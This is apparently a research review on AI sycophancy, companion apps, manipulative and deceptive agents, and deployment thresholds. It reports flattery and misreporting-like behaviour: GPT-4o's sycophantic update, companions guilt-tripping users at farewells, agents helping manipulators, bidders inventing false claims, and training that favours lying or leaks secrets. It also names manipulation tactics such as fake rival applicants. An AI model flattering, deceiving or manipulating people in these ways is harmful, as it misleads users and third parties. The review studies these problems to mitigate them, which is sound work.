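Getting people's attention may also be easier for a general assistant than for a campaign. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics, so a company that changed which positions its model argues for would already have an audience. Those users also come back, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen a persuasive effect. Even a small lasting effect could matter if it recurred every week, but people might equally get used to the arguments and stop listening.

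Private conversations are hard to observe, which is a reason to keep studying them but not evidence that the effects are large. AI companies could learn more than anyone else. For example, a provider could ask consenting users for their views on a few policies, randomly assign them to get balanced or one-sided answers about those policies from its assistant, and ask for their views again months later. Unlike participants in existing trials, these people would be using the assistant for their own purposes and could stop reading whenever they liked.

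## What harm comes from agents that are good at pleasing people?

An agent can harm people by assuring them that what they already believe is right. Suppose the manager who pressed a grieving colleague for a date later asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. A good friend might say yes and suggest an apology, but a sycophantic agent would say the manager was only looking after the team. Most people would enjoy the second answer more, and chatbots learn partly from what people enjoy.

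### How approval turns into flattery

Developers first train a chatbot to produce text, then train it on examples of good answers, and finally use reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the developer's software rates the chatbot's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rating combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

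The result depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose an honest answer to the manager scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If quality makes up 80 per cent of the rating, the honest answer is rated 7.4 and the flattering one 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer is rated 6.5 and the flattering one 7. A developer that gives more weight to approval can therefore train an agent to flatter users without intending to.

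### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several changes involving user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, so the new signal is a likely but unproven cause.

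OpenAI's update passed most of its tests before release. Scores on mathematics, coding and chat looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

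The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, credited to Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

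By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It said the model's behaviour raised safety concerns, including risks to mental health and the risk of emotional over-reliance. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user ratings looked good.

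The episode is strong evidence that approval can mislead a developer, because users' approval counted in favour of a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. It is weaker evidence of how much harm flattery does, because the company published no figures on what happened to the people who used the model that weekend.

### Advice in personal conflicts

Experiments give a better idea of the harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. On general requests for advice, the models approved 48 per cent more often than people who answered the same requests. This figure covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which were typically fewer than a third of all replies.

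The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. But a model that picked a side at random would also side with about half of the posters, so this result alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined a conflict in which online readers had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight exchanges. The table shows how much the flattered group differed from the criticised group on scales from 1 to 7.

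| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends included apologising, improving the situation and changing one's behaviour. The effect also appeared in messages to the other person, where three-quarters of the criticised participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of the flattered ones.

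People nevertheless preferred the flattering model. In the live experiment they rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but not its influence on them, and a friendly tone didn't change their judgements either. In the second experiment, flattery had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

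The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral adviser. In the live chat, one model was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The live-chat experiment also didn't establish who had been at fault, so some of those who refused to apologise may have been right.

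A later study that did include a neutral model had less alarming results. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict in a single conversation. Those who talked to the sycophantic model didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This is compatible with the earlier result, because blame and willingness to apologise are different things. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral model may be a poor baseline. It is fairly clear that agreeable and critical advisers leave people with different intentions, but how much of the difference comes from flattery is unknown.

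### Delusions

A few users may suffer much worse harm. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the April update supported outright delusions. Such reports are good evidence of what a model wrote but poor evidence that it made anyone ill, because a person developing a delusion may turn to a chatbot more often and steer it towards agreement. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania has the same limitation, since many of them would be ill even if ChatGPT did not exist.

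Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Eudaimonia*, cite an analysis by Moore and colleagues of chat logs from users who reported psychological harm. Chatbots in these logs claimed to be sentient much more often in long conversations. Long conversations may lead models to make such claims, or people who hope for a sentient partner may keep talking for longer. Logs from users who reported harm aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

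Experiments support part of the suspected mechanism. Flattery made people surer of themselves in the experiments on conflicts, and in other trials, models that argued for conspiracy theories raised people's belief in them. But those participants came from the general public, and becoming more confident about a quarrel is very different from losing touch with reality. Agreeable chatbots could plausibly worsen some delusions, but the case reports don't prove that they do.

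Researchers can't ethically assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with them. But a company that tries an update on a random group of users already has two comparable groups, and could count signs of psychosis in both. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 0.07 to 0.10 per cent would take about 150,000 users in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience. A higher count might not mean that the update had caused more psychosis, because an agreeable model might encourage people to voice delusions they already had.

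### Companions that make it hard to leave

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai exist to please people, offering friendship, romance or emotional support. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 52 per cent of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer.

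De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. GPT-4o played the users, chatting with popular apps for four exchanges before saying goodbye. In 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, the app answered with an emotional appeal. Some appeals tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others tried to make the user curious, for example by offering to show them a selfie. The study could not show whether apps respond differently to someone who has used them for several years.

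In experiments with 3,300 American adults, people who received the appeals engaged with the app up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as people who didn't. Someone who has said goodbye normally does very little, so even a large multiple may mean only a few more messages. Anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, kept people talking. The appeals also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that measured only minutes of use would see the appeals as an improvement until users left.

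Many people close an app without saying goodbye, which limits how often it can respond with an emotional appeal. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent contained a farewell. If the audited apps had similar rates, about 4 to 9 per cent of their conversations would include an emotional appeal. But farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones, so the most attached users probably receive these appeals most often.

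Attachment can become a burden even when an app makes no such appeal. Knox and colleagues point out that a relationship with a companion has no natural end, since software doesn't move away or grow old. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it, and who had avoided it ever since. Other users have described guilt about deleting an account. A company can also end the relationship on its own. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted with something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Knox and colleagues present most of their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test, and users' stories can't show how common such dependence is.

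One modest remedy could be to give an AI companion a story that ends well. Tamagotchis, digital pets of the 1990s, upset children when they died of neglect, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left.

### Loneliness and human contact

Companions also help people. De Freitas and colleagues report earlier research in which talking with a companion relieved loneliness, largely because users felt heard. In one of their datasets, 314 people talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A week of data can show that the conversations comfort people, but not whether they later see less of their friends.

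Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot.

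This difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute it to the chatbot raising the standard by which people judged their friends. People felt less understood by the chatbot than by other people, by 0.56 points with the neutral model but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked with a sycophantic model expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

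A chatbot may ease loneliness in the short term but make friends seem slightly less satisfying over a month. However, the two findings concern different products. Ibrahim's chatbots gave advice and kept no record of earlier conversations, whereas companion chatbots usually store information about their users. Three weeks may also be too short for people to withdraw from their friends.

Whether a companion's benefits outweigh its harms depends on what it is compared with. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if its user ends up worse off than with no companion or with a better-designed one. A lonely widower might be happier with a companion that makes him feel guilty for leaving than with none, but happier still with one that comforts him and lets him go to dinner. By this standard, the first companion is harmful even though it relieves his loneliness.

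### A test of boundaries

Huang and colleagues built Eudaimonia, a test of whether chatbots keep proper boundaries with users. They consulted psychologists and trust-and-safety specialists, who work to prevent harm to users of online services, and wrote a code of conduct with three aims. The test covers nine kinds of behaviour that break the code.

| Aim | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Be open about not being human | Faking human hesitations or slang; saying "we" as if it were human; not disclosing that it is an AI when a user seems to take it for a person |
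| Protect relationships between people | Inventing a body or a life story; presenting itself as having feelings; deferring to wrong or doubtful claims; unrequested flattery; offering itself as a substitute for human company |
| Avoid prolonging use for its own sake | Using hooks to extend a conversation, bring the user back or create dependence |

The questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that users agreed to share. Huang and colleagues selected 322 opening messages and rewrote 647 others to make violations more likely. Seven people who were shown pairs of real and rewritten messages did worse than chance at picking out the real one, so the rewritten messages seem realistic enough. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the answers of 26 models on 3,147 separate points.

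Grok 4.7, which xAI released in September 2026, had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra had 19.2 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 had 28.6 per cent, while the open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed around 60 per cent. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, violated 67.3 per cent of the points, so a developer can evidently change this behaviour quickly. Across all models, the most common failures were not disclosing that they were AI and offering themselves in place of human company, both at 63 per cent, followed by flattery at 54 per cent.

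Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 longer, private conversations. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best, which suggests that these two models had not merely learned the published questions. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 dropped from 5th and 6th to 11th and 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more as conversations went on.

These percentages don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Each point is in the test because at least one of three older models had failed on it, so the questions are unusually likely to provoke violations. A violation is a behaviour that earlier research links to risk, but nobody checked whether it hurt the user. Some of the rules are debatable. A user may find a chatbot's "we" harmless, and the code lets informed adults ask for role-play. The choice of judge matters less, because judges from two other companies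 produced almost the same ranking.

### Helping one person to manipulate another

An agent that pleases its user can also hurt someone else. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested whether an agent would help a user deceive, isolate or exploit another person. Half of its 110 requests came from would-be manipulators and half from people who feared someone was manipulating them. An agent that refused everything would fail the second group, who need advice about warning signs and boundaries.

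The agent ran on Llama 3.2, a small open model, in the OpenClaw program. It gave harmful help with 69 per cent of the manipulators' requests, and a general instruction to behave safely reduced this only to 60 per cent. A filter designed for this kind of harm reduced it to zero. The filter relied on the same model judge that measured its success, which weakens this result, although a second judge also found no harmful help. The filter also knew which side each request came from. Without this information, it still stopped the harmful replies but also blocked a good answer to someone who asked whether a chat partner was being manipulative.

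People found the harmful replies hard to identify. Advice on how to seem more trustworthy, for instance, can help someone nervous about dating or a fraudster. Three raters, compared in pairs, agreed on 81 per cent of a sample, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.49, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. One small model was easy to misuse in this test, but leading models may behave quite differently.

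### Weak skill or strong skill?

Agreeing with everybody takes very little social skill. In Cheng's live experiment, the model gained extra trust just by following an instruction to treat the user's actions as justified, without having to work out what anyone felt. Its replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, so they more often left out half of the social situation. This flattery resembles the warm note in the budget example, which was pleasant but didn't solve anything.

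Subtle flattery probably takes more social skill than obvious flattery, which people tend to distrust. To praise only what a user was secretly proud of, an agent would need a good idea of that user's hopes. The sycophantic model in Ibrahim's experiments made people feel understood, which is a social achievement even if its advice was no more informative.

Greater ability doesn't seem to prevent sycophancy. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are more capable than Grok 4.7 on a general index but broke Huang's code more often. Claude Opus 4.6's violation rate stayed at about 31 per cent when it was allowed to reason at length before answering, although written reasoning helps models considerably on tests of belief. Sycophancy is therefore better understood as a propensity than as a lack of skill. A flattering agent may be effective for a company that sells subscriptions, but it is not socially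 competent, however well it reads people, because it fails a user who sincerely asks whether to apologise.

Users often still rate a sycophantic agent highly. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic model. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging model more often praised its objectivity. A developer that relied only on users' preferences would release the sycophantic model.

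This preference deserves some weight. Someone whose father died yesterday may need comfort more than counterarguments, and few adults want a company to decide what is good for them. Knox and colleagues distinguish what a person wants now from what that person wants to want. A smoker who is trying to quit, for example, may still ask for a cigarette. A developer could respect both by first asking users how frank they want the advice to be, then asking a month later whether it served them well. The second question could catch a change of mind, since the manager might give the flattering answer five stars today and think less of it once the colleague has stopped replying.

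## Does greater social skill make an agent safer or more dangerous?

Greater social skill should make an agent less likely to misread people and hurt them by accident, but it may also make it easier for the agent to exploit them.

The worry about exploitation rests on a dual-use argument, which holds that the same abilities can serve good and bad ends. To help people well, an agent has to work out what they believe and feel, and it can use that knowledge to manipulate them. An agent that gets better at helping people therefore also gets better at manipulating them.

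### How sound is the dual-use argument?

To help people who want different things and don't say so, an agent has to understand them. For the SOTOPIA-Ω training dialogues, Zhang and colleagues had an agent guess the other side's interests from its replies, then look for things the agent valued highly and the other side did not. Suppose a tenant mainly wants to stay for two years, and her landlord mainly wants to avoid an empty flat. A two-year lease with a modest rent increase would suit both, but the landlord's agent is unlikely to propose it without guessing what she wants. Other kinds of help need much less insight. For example, an agent can mention the cancellation fee in a phone contract without knowing how the customer feels.

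The landlord's agent could also use its guess that the tenant dreads moving against her, by demanding the full increase. The second premise, that the same knowledge can serve both ends, is therefore correct. But manipulation often takes less knowledge than help does. To find a lease that suits the tenant, the agent needs to know what she can afford and how long she wants to stay. To frighten her into signing, it can invent a rival applicant, which would worry almost any tenant. Flattering people or making them feel guilty for saying goodbye also takes little knowledge of them. Keeping an agent ignorant of people's feelings would therefore remove much of its ability to help while leaving it many manipulative tactics.

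An agent that understands people better can probably manipulate them better, but it won't necessarily try to do so more often. The gain in ability may be small in a ten-minute argument about taxes, where persuasion seems to depend mostly on supplying many facts quickly. It could be larger for an assistant that knows someone well.

### Does skill include good conduct?

One reply to the dual-use argument is that social skill includes knowing and keeping norms, so more skilled agents should do less harm. This is partly right. The agent that deleted its own memory to appease an angry researcher would have done less damage if it had recognised that his demands were out of proportion. The agent that made a grieving colleague feel guilty was not socially competent by the definition used here.

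A definition doesn't determine what training produces, though. If training rewards an agent only for reaching its goal, the agent has a reason to keep a norm only when breaking it would get in the way. Suppose an honest message persuades the colleague to agree to a date half the time. A message with invented favours persuades her 70 per cent of the time if she doesn't discover the lie, and never if she does. If she discovers one lie in ten, lying works 63 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.7), so training favours it. Training favours honesty only if she discovers more than about 29 per cent of the lies, the point at which lying also works about half the time (0.71 × 0.7).

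Greater social skill can make an agent more dangerous, because a better liar gets caught less often. The risk of being caught helps keep agents honest when they deal with the same people repeatedly, but developers can't rely on it when agents deal with strangers. They also have to train agents to behave appropriately and measure whether they do.

### Skilled bullies and emotionally intelligent adults

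Psychologists have had a similar dispute about children who bully. In 1999 Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham challenged the view, held by many psychologists, that aggressive children lack social skills, for instance because they mistake accidents for hostile acts. They asked 193 children aged seven to ten what characters in stories thought and felt. Ringleaders of bullying scored higher than their followers, victims and the children who defended victims. This result makes sense because a ringleader has to know which insult will hurt and who will join in.

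Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge disputed this interpretation, and Sutton and his colleagues replied in *Socially undesirable need not be incompetent*. The two groups disagreed partly about whether a child's aims should count in judging competence, which is also the central question for AI agents.

Later research suggests that ringleaders know the norms but care less about the people they hurt. In 2011 Gianluca Gini, Tiziana Pozzoli and Marc Hauser found that bullies judged moral questions about as well as defenders did, and better than victims, but showed less compassion. Weak social understanding is also linked to some bullying. Sania Shakoor and colleagues, who followed more than 2,000 British children, reported in 2012 that poor theory of mind at age five predicted bullying, being bullied, or both at age 12. After adjustment for IQ and family circumstances, the link remained for victims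 and for children who were both bullies and victims, but not for those who only bullied.

Research on adults by Stéphane Côté and colleagues in 2011 fits the idea that social skill helps people act on whatever aims they already have. They measured how much people knew about managing emotions, one part of emotional intelligence. In one study, people who cared more about being moral behaved more generously in a game that set their own interest against the group's, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. In another, people with manipulative personalities treated colleagues worse, for example by embarrassing them in public, and that link was also stronger among those with more of this knowledge. These are correlations, so they can't prove that knowing more about managing emotions caused the behavior.

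Social skill probably serves an AI agent's aims, as it does a person's, and an agent gets its aims from training and instructions. But a single instruction from a principal can change how an agent treats everyone it deals with, whereas a manipulative person rarely becomes considerate overnight. People who understand another's pain also often feel some of it, which can restrain them. Nobody has shown that language models have a comparable restraint, although training may give them habits with a similar effect. The human studies also don't show how often agents will have harmful aims, which depends on the people who build and use them.

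### What improves when training rewards success

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do better in SOTOPIA's role-plays. The model first learned to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o. For the next stage, GPT-4o read whole conversations and judged how much each message had contributed to the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The basic reward for a message was:

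reward = score for the whole conversation × contribution of the message

Suppose the manager's agent scores 9 out of 10 for getting a new date. If GPT-4o rates the contribution of the message with the invented favours at 1, that message earns 9. A message of condolence rated at 0.2 earns 1.8. Yu and colleagues calculated such rewards for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, put them on a common scale and averaged them. They note that a misleading claim can help an agent negotiate a better result. Their reward would discourage such a claim only if it lowered one of the three scores.

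The table compares the model that had only imitated GPT-4o with the one that also received these rewards, across all 90 scenarios.

| Score | Rewarded? | Imitation only | With rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | Yes | 7.80 | 8.57 |
| Relationship | Yes | 3.08 | 3.81 |
| Knowledge | Yes | 4.56 | 6.00 |
| Financial and material benefits | No | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Believability | No | 8.99 | 8.99 |
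| Social rules | No | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Secrets | No | −0.09 | −0.61 |

All three rewarded scores rose, but the average score for keeping secrets fell by half a point to −0.61, on a scale that runs down to −10. A small drop in the average can still include serious leaks. If each leak lowered a conversation's score by five points, −0.61 would mean about one leak in eight conversations, compared with one in 55 before. The score for social rules was already close to its maximum of 0 and could hardly rise, so we can't tell from it whether the model became more considerate.

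The model may leak secrets because it talks more. On average, its messages grew from 37 to 77 words and its conversations from 14 to 20 turns. Models that Yu and colleagues trained on only one of the three rewards kept secrets well, scoring between −0.03 and −0.06. The harm appeared only when the rewards were combined. OpenAI's April 2025 update similarly combined changes that had each looked beneficial. But GPT-4o did the scoring, and the secret-keeping scores given by its predecessor, GPT-4, matched human ratings poorly, so someone should check the transcripts by hand.

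Yu and colleagues had people rate goal completion in 28 conversations per method. GPT-4o rated the final model 0.60 points higher than one trained only on goals, but people rated it just 0.09 points higher. The final model also wrote less toxic text in ordinary use than the imitation-only model, and both answered 86 per cent of a set of moral questions correctly. A model could avoid toxic language and answer moral questions correctly while still deceiving people. Yu and colleagues don't report what the model's partners gained or lost, and they acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulation and deception.

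Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ALSO*, improved agents without retraining the language model. Before each message, a small separate network chooses one of 12 strategies and adds it to the agent's instructions, then learns from the resulting score. Some strategies are considerate, such as asking about unspoken concerns. But one tells the agent to imply that its offer won't last or that it has attractive alternatives, without requiring either to be true. Another tells it to play down its interest in what it wants most.

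On SOTOPIA's hard tasks, ALSO raised the goal score from 6.52 to 7.11 and the relationship score from 1.32 to 2.43. The reward included social rules and secrets, but the published tables list only goals, relationships, knowledge and the overall average. Readers can't tell from these tables whether the agents broke more rules or revealed more secrets. Both players used ALSO in the main tests, so the results don't show how a partner without it would fare.

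The considerate strategies could work well. In one example, two characters dividing fruit without ALSO left an apple unclaimed and got a combined value of 10. With ALSO, both said which fruit they preferred, and they got 14. Across all scenarios, the strategies with the highest average rewards were arguing from logic and treating disagreement as useful. But every strategy, including pressure, did better on average than using none, so training a system on these scores would not clearly discourage it from using pressure.

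Competition can strengthen the incentive to deceive. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities and costs, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed. Even when nobody had mentioned deception, the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-round bids. The bidders could then review a session and rewrite their strategy. In the condition that allowed deception, Qwen3-Max's share of wins rose from 12 to 56 per cent after one rewrite, and its false claims became more frequent.

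Ying and colleagues conclude that agents left to improve themselves in competition drift towards deception, and that deceptive strategies carry over to new tasks better than honest ones. The drift is plausible, because the client could not check any claim and lies were unlikely to backfire. Honesty might have worked better if clients had checked references. But one rewrite is too few to support their claim that deception would remain the winning strategy in the long run. GPT-4o also played both the client and the auditor who counted the lies.

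### Can developers separate helpful from harmful skill?

A developer could reward an agent for the other party's gains as well as its user's. This works when both sides can gain, as with the fruit, but it protects nobody when they are only bargaining over a price. Take the bicycle that a user would buy for up to $100 and a seller would sell for $60 or more. If the agent counts the seller's gain with weight w, its reward at price p is:

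reward = (100 − p) + w × (p − 60)

If w is 0.5, the reward is 70 − 0.5p, so the agent still does best at the lowest price and benefits from any lie that lowers it. If w is 1, the reward is 40 at every price, so the agent has no reason to bargain for its user.

Rewarding good relationships looks more promising. When Yu and colleagues rewarded only the relationship score, the model scored 8.33 for goal completion, compared with 8.11 when they rewarded only goals. It also kept secrets slightly better. In these role-plays, treating the partner well apparently didn't make the agent less effective at reaching its own goals. However, a lie that the partner never discovers doesn't damage the relationship, so this reward wouldn't prevent careful deception.

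Developers could also penalise an agent for leaving others with false beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called belief misalignment. In one task, a seller trying to get a buyer to view a small house calls it "quite spacious". After each message, a language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature of the house, and the measure compares these beliefs with the truth. The measure can therefore count a true but misleading statement as deceptive. It matched people's judgements of deception better than the older measures tested.

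By default, the eight models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested were deceptive in about 26 per cent of their messages. Training with a penalty for deception reduced it by 77.6 per cent compared with other models trained to follow instructions. The listener was a language model with no reason to be suspicious, so the reduction might differ with people. Less deception alone also doesn't show that the two kinds of skill are separate, because an agent selling houses could create few false beliefs by saying almost nothing, but it would then sell few houses. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that ordinary training for success drove deception to nearly 100 per cent in three tasks, while a changed training method brought it close to zero and agents still succeeded at the tasks.

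A penalty for false beliefs leaves room for hard bargaining. The bicycle buyer's agent can refuse to go above $65 without misleading anyone. But the penalty misses manipulation that uses only the truth. If the landlord's agent keeps reminding the tenant how hard it is to move with a newborn, she may sign without having any false beliefs.

Instructing a model to be accurate is a simpler way to pursue the same aim. In the conspiracy experiments, these instructions made GPT-4o much less able to mislead people but hardly less able to correct them. This is the clearest evidence from human participants that harmful influence can be reduced without losing much helpful influence, though only on a subject where the facts are mostly on one side. The instructions did not stop GPT-4o from using true facts to mislead, but measuring the listener's final beliefs might also catch that.

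Developers can also train an agent to refuse particular tactics, such as false deadlines or appeals to guilt. How much effectiveness the agent loses may depend on the subject, since Gemini gained no clear advantage on public policy when Google DeepMind instructed it to manipulate, but gained some on investments and supplements. Researchers could easily measure the loss with ALSO by removing the strategies for pressure and feigned disinterest and running the role-plays again. Li and colleagues found that cutting the strategies from six categories to four lowered the overall score from 3.91 to 3.40. But they don't say which categories they removed, so the drop may come from losing considerate strategies.

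A list of forbidden tactics also covers only those someone thought to include. An agent forbidden to invent a rival applicant, for example, could still mention the tenant's baby in every message. In Sabour's experiments, GPT-4o manipulated people without being given a list of tactics.

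## How can measurements of social competence guide deployment?

No training method reliably removes manipulation while keeping all the helpful skill, so someone still has to decide whether a particular agent is fit for a particular job. Test scores can guide that decision through two kinds of threshold. The first is a minimum standard of skill for a role, which guards against agents that hand private emails to anyone who asks. The second is an upper limit on manipulative capability or propensity, which guards against agents that frighten tenants into signing leases. An agent above that limit needs safeguards or should stay unreleased.

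### Why not average the scores?

Suppose a firm scores two scheduling agents from 0 to 1. The first gets 0.9 for effectiveness and 0.5 for appropriateness, and the second gets 0.7 for both. Both average 0.7. If the firm requires at least 0.6 on each scale, only the second agent passes.

An average lets extra effectiveness make up for bad treatment, but the benefit and the harm usually go to different people, as when the manager gets the meeting and the colleague gets the guilt-laden message. Giving appropriateness more weight doesn't solve this. If it counts for three-quarters of the total, the first agent drops to 0.6, but an agent with 1.0 for effectiveness and 0.6 for appropriateness would still tie with the second agent at 0.7.

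The upper limit needs separate measurements of capability and propensity, because the right response depends on both.

| Manipulative capability | Manipulative propensity | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release the agent if it meets the minimum standard |
| High | Low | Release it with safeguards against misuse |
| Low | High | Retrain it |
| High | High | Withhold it |

An agent that manipulates clumsily needs retraining because a guilt trip can hurt someone even if it doesn't change their mind. Testers should use the instructions principals will actually give, including "get a date this week whatever it takes".

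### A scheduling agent and a companion

The next table applies the rule to the manager's scheduling agent and to a companion for lonely adults. The thresholds are invented, and a real firm would have to justify its own.

| | Scheduling agent | Companion for lonely adults |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum effectiveness | Wins at least 0.6 of the available value in calendar negotiations | Leaves users less lonely after three months than similar people without it |
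| Minimum appropriateness | Recipients accept at least 95 per cent of its messages | Makes serious errors in at most 1 in 1,000 crisis conversations |
| Upper limit | Makes false claims or appeals to guilt in at most 1 in 1,000 messages, even when its user demands a result | Makes emotional appeals after at most 1 in 1,000 farewells, and doesn't reduce the time users spend with other people |
| Supervision | The manager approves sensitive messages | Trained staff review conversations that a detector flags |
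| Reason to withdraw it | It exceeds the limit in use, or leaks someone's medical details | An update pushes errors or appeals above the limits, or users start to withdraw from friends |

Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench could provide the scheduling agent's first score. The four models it tested each averaged below 0.5 on calendar tasks, so a minimum of 0.6 would have excluded all of them. The firm might reasonably accept a lower score if its human assistants did no better, but it would first have to test them on the same tasks. The tests should also include manipulative counterparties, which most of those models handled badly.

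To test appropriateness, people could play colleagues who are bereaved, ill or politely refusing a request, and judge whether each of the agent's messages is tactful. Testers should also check every factual claim against the information the agent had, since recipients can miss a lie.

At first the manager could approve every message. After a few hundred messages without a problem, the agent could send routine ones without approval, but still hold for approval any that mention illness or death or go outside the firm. Approval does little to protect the colleague if the manager wants to pressure her, so each message should say that software wrote it and name a person she can complain to.

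A companion is effective for its users if it makes them less lonely, so the firm can't score it by minutes of conversation. The firm could randomly assign several hundred volunteers to the companion or a waiting list, then measure their loneliness and time spent with other people over three months. A third group should get a companion with a different design for comparison.

The crisis tests need whole conversations spread over simulated weeks, as the Raine case suggests. The firm also has to define a serious error narrowly, because OpenAI's clinicians disagreed so often about replies to people in distress that no agent could satisfy each of them in 999 conversations out of 1,000. They would probably agree much more often about gross errors, such as giving advice on a method of suicide.

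Withdrawing a companion can hurt people too, as it did when Replika removed erotic role-play. The firm should keep the previous version ready to restore, and if it has to close the service, it should stop new sign-ups first and give existing users plenty of warning.

### How many tests rule out a rare failure?

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds low, but it takes many tests to establish. If an agent fails at rate p and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is:

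P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

An agent that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a chance of 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent, of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. The tests don't show that the rate is zero, because an agent that fails once in 1,500 conversations would still pass them all about 14 per cent of the time.

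If an agent completes n tests without a failure, its highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 conversations therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Supporting a claim of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests if there are no failures, or about 4,700 if there is one.

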